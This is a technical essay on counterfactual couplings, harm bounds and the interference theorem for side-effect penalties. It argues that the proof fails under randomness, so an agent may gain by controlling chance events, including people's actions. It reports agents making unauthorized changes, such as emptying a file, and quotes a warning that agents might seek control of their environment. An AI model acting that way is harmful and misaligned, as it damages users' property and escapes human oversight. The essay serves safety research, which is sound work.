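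The three functions give different answers for a patient who took the drug and did not recover. With the "least harm" function, p must be above 0.6, so this patient would not have recovered without the drug either. With the "most harm" function, p must be 0.4 or less, so the patient would certainly have recovered without it. With the function in between, the chance that the patient would have recovered without the drug is one half. A court that knew both recovery rates exactly could still reach any of these conclusions.

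A larger clinical trial would not show which column of the table is right, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. A trial measures only the two recovery rates, which are the same in every column. A finer description of the patients could help. If a blood test identified 40 per cent of them, and a trial then showed that these patients always recover without the drug and never recover with it, the "most harm" column would be right. Part of what had been treated as noise would then belong to the state. But if the remaining randomness has no hidden cause, there is nothing further to measure.

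In general, if the chance of a good outcome is p₀ without the action and p₁ with it, the chance of harm lies between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

The two limits coincide if either probability is 0 or 1, so the ambiguity arises only when the results of acting and of doing nothing are both random. If the result of doing nothing is certain, only one coupling is possible, even if the result of acting is random.

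The coupling also doesn't affect averages. Oberst and Sontag prove that if the model's transition probabilities are right, we can infer the seed of every recorded run, rerun each with a new policy and average the rewards to get the new policy's true expected reward. For example, removing the drug would lower the treated patients' recovery rate from 60 to 50 per cent in both columns. Of every 100 treated patients, it would make 50 worse and 40 better in the "most harm" column, and 10 worse and none better in the "least harm" column.

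Someone who wants only the average effect can therefore choose whichever coupling is most convenient. In a simulation, the "least harm" coupling needs the fewest patients because the two outcomes rarely differ. Estimating the 10-point difference with a standard error of one point takes 900 pairs of simulated patients with that coupling, 4,900 with independent draws and 8,900 with the "most harm" coupling. Testing all policies on the same lists of random numbers, as Ng and Jordan do, can similarly reduce the number of simulations needed.

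Over many steps, using "the same seed" also requires deciding which random draw belongs to which event. Suppose a traffic simulator gives each car the next number on a list. If a robot's action keeps one car off the road, every later car gets a number that would have gone to another car, even though the list is unchanged. Giving each car its own list avoids this, and is a different choice of coupling.

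### Four possible outcomes

With only two outcomes, it may seem natural to assume that a drug that helps on average harms nobody. With more outcomes it is harder to say which coupling is the natural one. Oberst and Sontag give an example with two actions and these probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

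We can turn a uniform draw between 0 and 1 into an outcome by assigning each outcome an interval whose length is its probability. If the intervals follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 under the action taken means that the draw was between 0.25 and 0.5, so the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, outcome 2 still means a draw between 0.25 and 0.5, but the alternative would certainly have led to outcome 4. Both orderings give mechanisms with exactly the probabilities in the table.

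Oberst and Sontag find the move from 2 to 3 unintuitive because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the chance of outcome 2 unchanged. Their objection is a good one if the numbers are names of four unrelated diseases. But if they are degrees of severity, the alternative action makes the illness worse across the board, and a patient who would have been at level 2 ends up at level 3.

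### Morgenbesser's coin

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1970s. You decline to bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Would you have won if you had bet? Sidney Morgenbesser observed that the answer seems to be obviously yes. Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, traces the case to a 1978 paper by Michael Slote, who suggested that this answer might be wrong because, if you had bet, "the coin might have come up differently".

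Morgenbesser's answer compares the two cases on the same seed, while Slote's uses a fresh run. A one-line causal model gives Morgenbesser's answer. Let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W = B × H be 1 if you win. In fact, B was 0 and H was 1. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out a method in which we change B to 1 and keep H as it was, so W becomes 1.

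The main reason for this answer is that betting has no causal influence on the coin. Goodsell reports an example from Dorothy Edgington in which a rival wins a lottery at odds of a million to one. If every change called for a fresh draw, the rival would almost certainly have lost had you scratched your nose a moment earlier, which is hard to believe. *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips, 2007) describes a traveller who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of chance events. The traveller's absence had no effect on those events, so it is natural to think that the plane would have crashed even with the traveller aboard.

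Causal independence is also a reason to keep some of the noise fixed in a safety comparison. If a gust would have blown at the same moment whatever the robot did, it makes sense to use that gust in both runs. But causal independence does not settle the drug example, because the action affects the process whose outcome is random. It also would not settle Morgenbesser's case if betting meant that someone else had to toss the coin.

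Goodsell argues that even the original intuition is mistaken. Suppose infinitely many isolated coins all happen to land heads, and call a collection of coins mixed if it has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. The other coins cannot affect any given coin, so it seems that coin would still have landed heads if the others had been mixed. But adding one coin to an infinite collection doesn't change whether it is mixed, so the others are mixed exactly when the whole collection is. The coin would therefore still have landed heads if the whole collection had been mixed. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so they would all have landed heads if the collection had been mixed, which is impossible because a mixed collection includes tails.

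The argument assumes that necessarily equivalent "if" clauses have the same consequences, an assumption some philosophers would rather reject. Goodsell keeps it and concludes that we cannot say how Morgenbesser's coin would have landed. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, also questions the consensus that the bet would have won. A model with a random seed avoids the contradiction because it changes only the action and specifies which draws stay fixed, but this consistency doesn't show that it fixes the right draws.

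### Whether there is a fact to find

According to the best-known theory of such conditionals, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, if C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. In 1979 Lewis proposed standards under which the most similar worlds are those that match ours perfectly for as long as possible without large violations of the laws of nature. As *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* explains, Lewis restricted these standards to deterministic worlds. Once a deterministic world has diverged from ours, only a violation of its laws could restore a perfect match. In an indeterministic world, chance alone could restore it, so under these standards the closest world would be one where that happened. Lewis returned to the indeterministic case in 1986.

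Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about what to say when several possibilities are equally close. Stalnaker accepted a principle called conditional excluded middle. For a fair coin that nobody ever tosses, it implies that either "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" or "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis rejected the principle.

Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, sets out an argument from chance for Lewis's side. The coin would have had some chance of landing tails, so it might have landed tails. If it might have landed tails, it is false that it would have landed heads. By the same reasoning, it is also false that it would have landed tails.

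Probability also supplies an argument for Stalnaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that most people put the probability of each claim at 50 per cent. The two cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100 per cent, which is hard to explain if both are false. *Talking about worlds* notes that Lewis conceded that his own position, denying both halves of such a pair, sounds like a contradiction.

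Stalnaker held that there is sometimes no determinate answer, because similarity is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the claims true, but nothing settles which way is correct. The random-seed models have much the same structure. Each function from noise to outcomes gives a definite answer for each seed, but the transition probabilities do not determine which function to use.

Other theories hold that only the chances are determinate. On these theories, "If someone had tossed the coin, its chance of landing heads would have been one half" is true, but they differ on claims that mention no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes several answers. Hannes Leitgeb counts such a claim as true if the chance would have been high enough. The drawback is that small risks add up, so "it would have been safe at step t" could be true for each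 of 1,000 steps while "it would have been safe at all of them" is false. Alan Hájek requires a chance of 1 and accepts that most ordinary claims of this kind are false. Even "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, because quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance that all the air would leave the room. Alexander Kocurek argues that such claims are unsettled rather than false.

If only the chances are determinate, comparing distributions gives all the information there is. The question of whether the drug harms 0, 20 or 40 per cent of patients then has no correct answer, because counting the patients harmed assumes that each patient has a definite outcome under each treatment. Lin points out that the potential outcome framework, which is standard in the health and social sciences, has included this assumption since the 1970s, and that the statistician Dawid challenged it in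 2000. Lin also shows that one of the framework's most important results, a method for estimating a treatment's average effect on the people who comply with their assignment in a trial, still holds without it. That result concerns an average, whereas the share of patients harmed cannot be defined from two sets of chances alone.

### Assumptions that select one coupling

Researchers who need a single answer for two outcomes usually assume monotonicity. Under this assumption, an action that makes the good outcome more likely overall does not turn a good outcome into a bad one for any seed. In the drug example, this selects the "least harm" column. The assumption is reasonable if the drug can only help, but false if it cures many patients and poisons a few.

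For more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose we observed outcome i. Under another action, the outcome could have been j instead only if

(new probability of j) / (old probability of j) > (new probability of i) / (old probability of i).

In the four-outcome example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. So a run that ended in outcome 2 could have ended in outcome 4 under the alternative action, but not in outcome 3.

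The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, and adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The outcome with the largest total occurs. This produces each outcome with the right probability. To find out what another action would have led to, we keep the random numbers that fit the observed outcome and change only the probabilities. In the four-outcome example, this gives outcome 2 again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23, which differs from what either interval mechanism gives.

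With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. Someone who uses the Gumbel-max model to look for patients harmed by a drug that helps on average will therefore never find any, whatever the data. This is a serious limitation for a safety assessment, because the model's assumptions rule out the harm that the assessor is looking for.

Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, match the coupling to the type of outcome. They use the Gumbel-max model for unordered categories and a single shared draw for ordered ones, such as a bank's risk tiers. With the shared draw, a change that raises the underlying score never lowers anyone's tier. In tests on artificial systems, the wrong coupling made the error in counterfactual predictions three to nine times as large, even when the model fitted the data equally well, and more data did not reduce the extra error. They also note that the modeller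 has to supply the order, and a mistake in it does not show up in the model's fit.

A counterfactual can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the coupling. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood sugar and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although the new policy was worse. The Gumbel-max reruns were just as optimistic on average, as expected from the result about averages. But they also showed which patients, about 10 per cent of the total, had died and supposedly would have lived under the new policy. In one of these patients' records, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A doctor reading that record could see why the prediction was wrong.

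### Bounds over all couplings

Another response is to calculate the whole range of answers. This is close to Stalnaker's view, since a claim that holds for every admissible coupling does not depend on which one is right. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this for MDPs in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They treat each value of the noise as a table that lists the next state for every state and action. A causal model assigns a probability to each table so that the totals match the MDP's transition probabilities. The bounds on a counterfactual are the lowest and highest values that any such model gives.

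Searching these models directly is feasible only for the smallest problems, since 10 states and 4 actions already give 10⁴⁰ tables. Lally and colleagues prove that the answer always reduces to short formulas, and their method ran 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

Without further assumptions, the bounds can be too wide to use. For the patient who took the drug and did not recover, the chance of recovery without it lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Lally and colleagues therefore usually add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome never makes it less likely under another action, and that failing to observe a possible outcome never makes it more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of their examples, a state has a 0.6 chance of following from a certain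 position, and the model raises this to 0.65 after a run in which that state was possible but did not occur.

In the four-outcome example, outcomes 2, 3 and 4 can each have any probability from 0 to 1 without these assumptions. With them, outcome 3 has probability 0, outcome 2 has a probability of at least 0.5, and outcome 4 has a probability of at most 0.5. For the patient who took the drug, the range shrinks from [0, 1] to exactly 0. Stability alone is enough to cause this, for the same reason as in the Gumbel-max model. Here, bounds "over all causal models" cover only the models that satisfy both assumptions. The method also works without the assumptions, and leaving them out is safer for questions about harm.

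The width of the bounds depends mainly on how random the environment is. In a gridworld, where an agent moves between squares and must avoid a dangerous one, the average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable version and 0.55 in a much more random one. Dropping both assumptions raised these averages only to 0.10 and 0.65. In a sepsis simulation, the average width was 0.14 with or without the assumptions.

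For each recorded run, Lally and colleagues then looked for the policy that would have done best under the least favourable model within the bounds, and compared it with the policy chosen by assuming the Gumbel-max model. The table shows the average reward under the least favourable model over 100 recorded runs.

| Environment | Policy chosen using bounds | Policy chosen using Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
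| Gridworld, more predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Gridworld, more random | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |

The method selects the policies in the middle column for their worst-case reward, so they were certain to do at least as well in this comparison. But the size of the gap shows how much a policy can depend on an assumption that no data could confirm. Results on more ordinary measures were mixed. When the recorded sepsis run had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average across sampled models, though neither policy reliably improved on the recorded outcome. In the more random gridworld, the cautious policy kept to the recorded actions unless a change was sure to help.

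The bounds also assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and that no hidden factor affects both the choice of action and its result. The sepsis policy trained without blood sugar readings shows what can go wrong when a model leaves out something important.

### Harm rates in reinforcement learning

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) trains a learner to maximize the outcome minus a penalty proportional to the harm rate. An action's harm rate is the probability that its immediate outcome is strictly worse than the outcome of a reference action would have been for the same individual. In the paper's opening example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two successive stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery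 at only the first stage gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

That example lists what would have happened to every patient under both treatments. Real data do not, so Li and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, and they also assume a coupling. For outcomes that follow a normal distribution, the coupling comes down to one number, the correlation ρ between an individual's outcomes under the two actions. The harm rate is then

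Φ( (average outcome of reference − average outcome of action) / σ ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. The higher the correlation, the smaller σ is. Suppose the action is better by 1 on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 31 per cent if ρ is −1, 24 per cent if ρ is 0 and 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 1 it falls to zero.

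Li and colleagues acknowledge that ρ cannot be determined from any data on outcomes, and recommend trying a range of plausible values. They did this with a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only on outcomes scored 6.06, with a harm rate of 27 per cent. With a moderate penalty, the harm rate fell to between 8 and 11 per cent, depending on ρ, and the score fell to between 5.1 and 5.2. The policy implied by the historical treatments did worse on both counts, with a score of 3.3 and a harm rate of 38 per cent.

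The policy trained only on outcomes does not depend on ρ, but its harm rate should vary with ρ according to the formula. The reported rate is 26.8 per cent for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the final evaluation used a single value of ρ. If so, the experiment tested how ρ affects the policy that the method learns, but not how much harm that policy would do if the true correlation were different.

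## The interference theorem for deterministic environments

The interference theorem of Krakovna and colleagues also depends on a comparison with a default, such as doing nothing. It concerns an extra reward meant to stop an AI agent from damaging its surroundings while it does a task.

### The side-effects problem

A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not require. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else that the robot might damage.

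Current AI agents still have this problem. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models attempted the same 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2 per cent of the runs included a change that the user had not authorized. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents completed 95 per cent of 150 tasks, but did so without a particular kind of damage in only 37 per cent. In one task, an agent had to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and would not add them again if someone reran it. The agent prevented the repetition by emptying the first file. The benchmark includes only tasks in which an earlier agent had done this kind of damage, so the 37 per cent is not a typical rate.

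Both benchmarks specify, task by task, which changes count as damage. A general rule would avoid this work, but simple rules have drawbacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would resist all change, including natural events and the actions of others. It suggests instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy. Another common rule rewards the agent for still being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the task itself is irreversible. An agent that makes an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

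### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, a robot that has broken a vase cannot put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent, during its current task, for remaining able to do a future task that it does not yet know.

Each possible future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state. Let F(i) be the probability that the future task is task i. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal. With a discount factor of g per step, the task is worth gᴺ to an agent N steps from the goal. If the agent cannot reach the goal, the task is worth 0.

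At each step of the current task, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus the auxiliary reward

β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · gᴺ,

where N is the agent's present distance from the goal of task i. D is 1 if the current task ends in this state and 1 − g otherwise. This weighting treats discounting as a chance of 1 − g, at every step, that the current task stops and the future task begins.

The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. If it is too high, an agent asked to make an omelette will save the eggs in case it needs them later, so Krakovna and colleagues use the highest value that still lets the agent complete its task. Victoria Krakovna told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that a designer could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent acts, but she called this ad hoc. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a related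 approach to side effects, but its method adjusts the weight during operation instead of keeping it fixed.

### Why the agent takes the food away

Suppose a person is about to eat a meal. Once the meal is gone, the agent can no longer do any future task that involves it, so it can earn more auxiliary reward by taking the food away, even though the meal has nothing to do with its current task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In the AXRP episode, Krakovna also warns that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to stop people from closing off its options.

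The paper gives a minimal example with two states, x₀ and x₁. We can think of x₀ as the meal being on the table and x₁ as the person having eaten it. The agent starts in x₀. Action a (doing nothing) leads to x₁, and action b (holding the meal out of reach) keeps the agent in x₀. No action leads from x₁ back to x₀. The default policy always picks a.

There are two future tasks. Task 0 is to reach x₀, and task 1 is to reach x₁. From x₀, task 0 is worth 1 and task 1 is worth g, because the agent can still let the person eat. From x₁, task 0 is worth 0 and task 1 is worth 1. The auxiliary reward at each step is therefore

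- in x₀: β(1 − g) · (F(0) + g · F(1));
- in x₁: β(1 − g) · F(1).

Both policies collect the same reward at the first step. After that, the default policy is always in x₁, and a policy that always picks b is always in x₀. The discounts on the later steps, g + g² + g³ + …, add up to g/(1 − g), so the factor 1 − g cancels. The totals are

- doing nothing: first reward + gβ · F(1);
- holding the meal: first reward + gβ · (F(0) + g · F(1)).

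Holding the meal is better if F(0) + g · F(1) is greater than F(1), which means that

F(0) > (1 − g) · F(1).

With g = 0.99, the agent gains by holding the meal unless task 1 is at least 100 times as likely as task 0. With g = 0.9, β = 1 and equally likely tasks, doing nothing earns 0.545 in total and holding the meal earns 0.95.

### The definition of an interference incentive

Krakovna and colleagues define interference using a baseline policy π′, which represents the default course of action. It need not be safe or useful. If something bad happens under the baseline policy, the agent did not cause it, so it doesn't count as a side effect. They assume that the designer supplies this policy, and acknowledge that the choice is often not obvious. For example, some environments have no action that clearly amounts to doing nothing.

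The definition then removes the task. In the no-reward setting, the states, actions and transitions stay the same, but the task reward is zero everywhere, so the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. Let W(π) be the expected discounted total that policy π earns in this setting from the starting state. There is an interference incentive if some policy π has

W(π) > W(π′).

An agent without a task has no legitimate reason to depart from the default, so any gain from doing so must come from the auxiliary reward. In the meal example, holding the meal is such a departure. The definition doesn't depend on whether the departure is harmful, so an agent that gains by taking away a poisoned meal also has an interference incentive.

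### The reference agent

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by adding an imaginary second agent, the reference agent, which follows the baseline policy. Both agents start the current task in the same state. After t steps, the real agent is in state sₜ and the reference agent is in state s′ₜ. The calculation then samples a future task and assumes that both agents take the quickest route to its goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the task gives its reward only once both have arrived.

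If the agent is N steps from the goal and the reference agent is N′ steps from it, the payment comes after max(N, N′) steps. The future task is therefore worth

g^max(N, N′).

Suppose g is 0.9 and the reference agent is three steps from the goal. The task is worth 0.73 if the real agent is also three steps away. If the real agent falls behind the reference agent, say to five steps away, the value drops to 0.59, but if it gets ahead, say to one step away, the value stays at 0.73.

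The new reward still discourages side effects. If the real agent breaks a vase that would have survived under the baseline policy, it loses the reward for tasks that need the vase, because the reference agent can still do them and the real agent cannot. But the reference agent has let the person eat the meal, so tasks that need the meal now give no reward, whatever the real agent does. With the same numbers as before, doing nothing still earns 0.545, but holding the meal now earns only 0.5.

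In a deterministic environment, this reward gives the same incentives as a penalty that *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed. For each possible goal, that penalty is the amount by which the agent's value gᴺ falls short of the baseline value g^N′, or zero otherwise. This shortfall equals g^N′ − g^max(N, N′). The agent cannot change N′, so it reduces the penalty exactly when it increases the new reward. Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2020 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, found it encouraging that a more principled starting point led to similar results. The 2018 paper had described interference only informally, through examples.

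### The proof, line by line

The theorem is that in a deterministic environment, no policy π earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy π′, i.e. W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every π. There is therefore no interference incentive. R(s, s′) denotes the auxiliary reward when the agent is in state s and the reference agent is in state s′. The proof starts with an arbitrary policy π.

W(π) = Σₜ gᵗ · R(sₜ, s′ₜ)

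This is the definition of the no-reward value. It involves no average, because a deterministic policy has a single run in a deterministic environment. If π picks some actions at random, the argument applies to each run it could produce, and therefore to their average.

= Σₜ gᵗ · (1 − g)β · Σᵢ F(i) · g^max(N, N′)

This line writes out the auxiliary reward. N and N′ are the two agents' distances from the goal of task i at step t.

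≤ Σₜ gᵗ · (1 − g)β · Σᵢ F(i) · g^N′

The larger of the distances N and N′ is at least N′, and a longer delay means a heavier discount, so g^max(N, N′) is at most g^N′. All the other factors are zero or more, so the inequality also holds for the sum.

= Σₜ gᵗ · R(s′ₜ, s′ₜ)

If the real agent were in the same state as the reference agent, N would equal N′, and the task would be worth exactly g^N′.

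= W(π′)

An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent at every step. Both start in the same state and take the same actions, and each action has only one possible outcome.

The argument therefore has two steps. First, no policy can make a future task worth more than g^N′, because the task gives no reward before the reference agent arrives. This is true for any pair of distances, however they came about. Second, the baseline policy attains g^N′ on every task, because its run is identical to the reference run. The second step relies on determinism, since with random outcomes two agents that follow the same policy can end up in different states.

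The proof also relies on two assumptions missing from the theorem's statement. One is that the baseline policy is deterministic. Otherwise, the real agent and the reference agent could choose different actions even in a deterministic environment.

The other assumption is that the current task never ends, since the proof sets D to 1 − g at every step. Suppose instead that the agent can end its task at any time, and does so just before the person eats. D is then 1, so the agent collects the full value of the future tasks while the meal is still available to both agents. Under the baseline policy, the task continues and the meal disappears, along with the value of every task that needs it. The agent may therefore earn more by stopping early, which meets the formal definition of an interference incentive even though the agent hasn't touched the food.

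### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, the baseline policy is optimal when the agent has no task. Other policies may do equally well, since an agent loses nothing by getting closer to a goal than the reference agent is. The theorem doesn't specify how the auxiliary reward should rank worse policies. That ranking matters once the agent has a task, because completing it usually means departing from the baseline. AXRP host Daniel Filan raised this point, and Krakovna agreed that it was important but had no good answer. She called the definition of interference the best precise one available so far, but not the final one.

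*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes another limit, that this reward protects only the agent's own future options. The person with the meal keeps it only because the agent gains nothing by taking it. If the agent made life harder for the person but left all its own future tasks as easy as before, the auxiliary reward would not change.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in small, deterministic gridworlds. An agent moves one square at a time or stays put, and it earns 1 for reaching a goal, such as collecting a coin.

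- Sushi: a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent interferes if it pushes the dish off the belt on its way to the goal.
- Vase: a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can go around it.
- Box: a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).
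- Soko-coin: the agent has to collect two or three coins, with as many boxes in the way. It can get to the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it cannot move them back.

The agents learned by trial and error. Some had no auxiliary reward, some were rewarded for being able to return to the start, and some received the future task reward. Krakovna and colleagues tested the future task reward with and without the baseline policy, and compared exact calculation of the future tasks' values with estimates from a small neural network. Training lasted 50,000 episodes in most environments and up to a million in Soko-coin. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other environments) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring. The averages cover 10 repetitions for agents that used exact values and 50 for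 those that used a network.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

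As the theory predicts, the exact agent interfered with the sushi in every episode when it had no baseline policy and in none when it had one. The baseline made no difference in the other environments, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. The network agent still interfered in about one episode in 20 with the baseline. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact values and does not cover an agent that learns from estimates. In the largest environment, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network agent caused about one side effect per episode.

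The reward for returning to the start worked in Vase, where the agent can reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. It failed in Box and Soko-coin, where the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. Its result of zero in Sushi is misleading, because the agent cannot return to the starting state there whatever it does, so the reward is always zero and has no influence. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used two finer measures to compare the agent's options with those available in the starting state, and both measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt.

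### The reviewers' objection

The paper by Krakovna and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2020. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, some reviewers were concerned about the use of gridworlds and the need for "simplistic rewards and determinism". One objected that the approach worked only in deterministic environments, and only for future tasks with a single goal state and a yes-or-no reward. The reviewers agreed to accept the paper after the authors replied and proposed changes.

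Krakovna and colleagues justify the simple rewards by arguing that complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that keeps each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. Not every task breaks down this way, but the proof also works without the restriction to simple rewards. Suppose a future task has any reward, and define its value as the lower of the best scores that the two agents could achieve from their current states. This value never exceeds the reference agent's best score, and it equals that score when the agent follows the baseline policy, so both steps of the proof still work. The restriction to deterministic environments is harder to remove because the second step depends on it.

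## Where the interference proof fails under randomness

The first step of the theorem's proof is that no policy can make a future task worth more than g^N′, where N′ is the reference agent's distance from the goal. This still holds in a stochastic environment, but the second step fails because the baseline policy may no longer attain that value.

### One policy, two runs

When outcomes are random, the distances N and N′ are random too, and W(π) becomes an average over everything that could happen to the two agents. For any particular pair of distances, g^max(N, N′) is still at most g^N′. An inequality that holds for every pair also holds on average, so

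average of g^max(N, N′) ≤ average of g^N′.

The proof then equates the right-hand side with what the baseline policy earns. This is correct if an agent following the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, but in a stochastic environment the two agents' states only have the same distribution. The algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues samples the real and reference agents' next states separately at every step, so two agents that start together and follow the same policy can end up in different states. The right-hand side is still an upper bound, but the baseline policy may fall short of it, and another policy may get closer.

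### The visitor and the vase

An appendix to the paper describes an agent in a room with a vase. The agent's baseline policy is to stay where it is. A visitor walks in and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking the vase over. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone when this happens, and not to break the vase when it doesn't.

The paper does not calculate any rewards for this case, so the scores below are an added illustration. They are calculated by evaluating the future tasks once, after the visit, with equal weight on each task and without the constant factor β · D.

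The task "vase intact" is worth 1 if the vase survives in both the agent's run and the reference agent's run, and 0 otherwise, because nobody can repair a broken vase. If the agent does nothing, each vase survives independently with probability 0.9, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent stops the visitor, its own vase always survives and the expected score rises to 0.90, which is the maximum and can be reached only by interfering.

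The added task "vase broken" is worth 1 if the vase is broken in both runs. Otherwise it is worth 0.5, because at least one agent still has to break its vase, which takes time.

| What the agent does | Vase intact | Vase broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.505 | 1.315 |
| Stops the visitor | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the visitor is clumsier and breaks the vase 90 per cent of the time, the totals are 0.915 for doing nothing, 0.60 for stopping the visitor and 0.95 for breaking the vase. The agent now does best by breaking the vase itself, which is the kind of damage the auxiliary reward was meant to prevent. In both cases some policy earns more than the baseline, so there is an interference incentive.

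The 2018 penalty has the same problem if the baseline state comes from a separate draw. At a breakage probability of 0.1, the expected penalties are 0.135 for doing nothing, 0.05 for stopping the visitor and 0.90 for breaking the vase. Subtracting them from the ceiling of 1.45 gives the totals in the table.

### The incentive to remove randomness

When the two runs are independent, the score for doing nothing is a weighted average of the scores for the outcomes that doing nothing can lead to. An agent that does nothing ends up with an intact vase 90 per cent of the time and a broken one 10 per cent of the time, so it scores

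0.9 × 1.40 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1.315.

An average is never higher than the largest number in it. So an agent that can choose which of the possible outcomes occurs can do at least as well as it would by leaving the outcome to chance, and strictly better unless all the outcomes score the same. In the vase example, the outcomes score the same only when the visitor breaks the vase with probability 2/3. Below 2/3 the agent gains by stopping the visitor, and above 2/3 it gains by breaking the vase.

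Roughly, the reward gives the agent an incentive to make the likelier outcome certain. The threshold is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because both tasks are possible with an intact vase, but only the second with a broken one. The agent also benefits from partial control. If it can lower the chance of breakage from 10 to 5 per cent, its score rises from 1.315 to about 1.36.

This makes the incentive broader than in the deterministic meal example, where the agent gained by preventing an event that would have closed off its options. With randomness, the agent can gain from controlling any chance event that affects future tasks, including one it would otherwise have no reason to prevent. Krakovna warned on AXRP that an agent might seek control of its environment to keep it stable. Her warning applies directly here, since people are often a large part of what makes an environment unpredictable.

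Averaging over enough runs removes the effect of luck when the quantity measured is a difference between two outcomes. Moghaddasi (2026) demonstrates this in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. To measure how much burning each simulated firefighting agent prevents, the benchmark replays a step of the fire without that agent's work. The measured benefit is never negative when the original step and the replay use the same random draws, but it is negative in 47 per cent of samples when they use independent draws, even though the agents' work cannot make the fire worse. The two methods still have the same average, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.

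The future task reward depends on the lower of two values rather than on a difference, and the average of the lower value depends on how the two runs are paired. More independent runs would only give a more precise estimate of 1.315.

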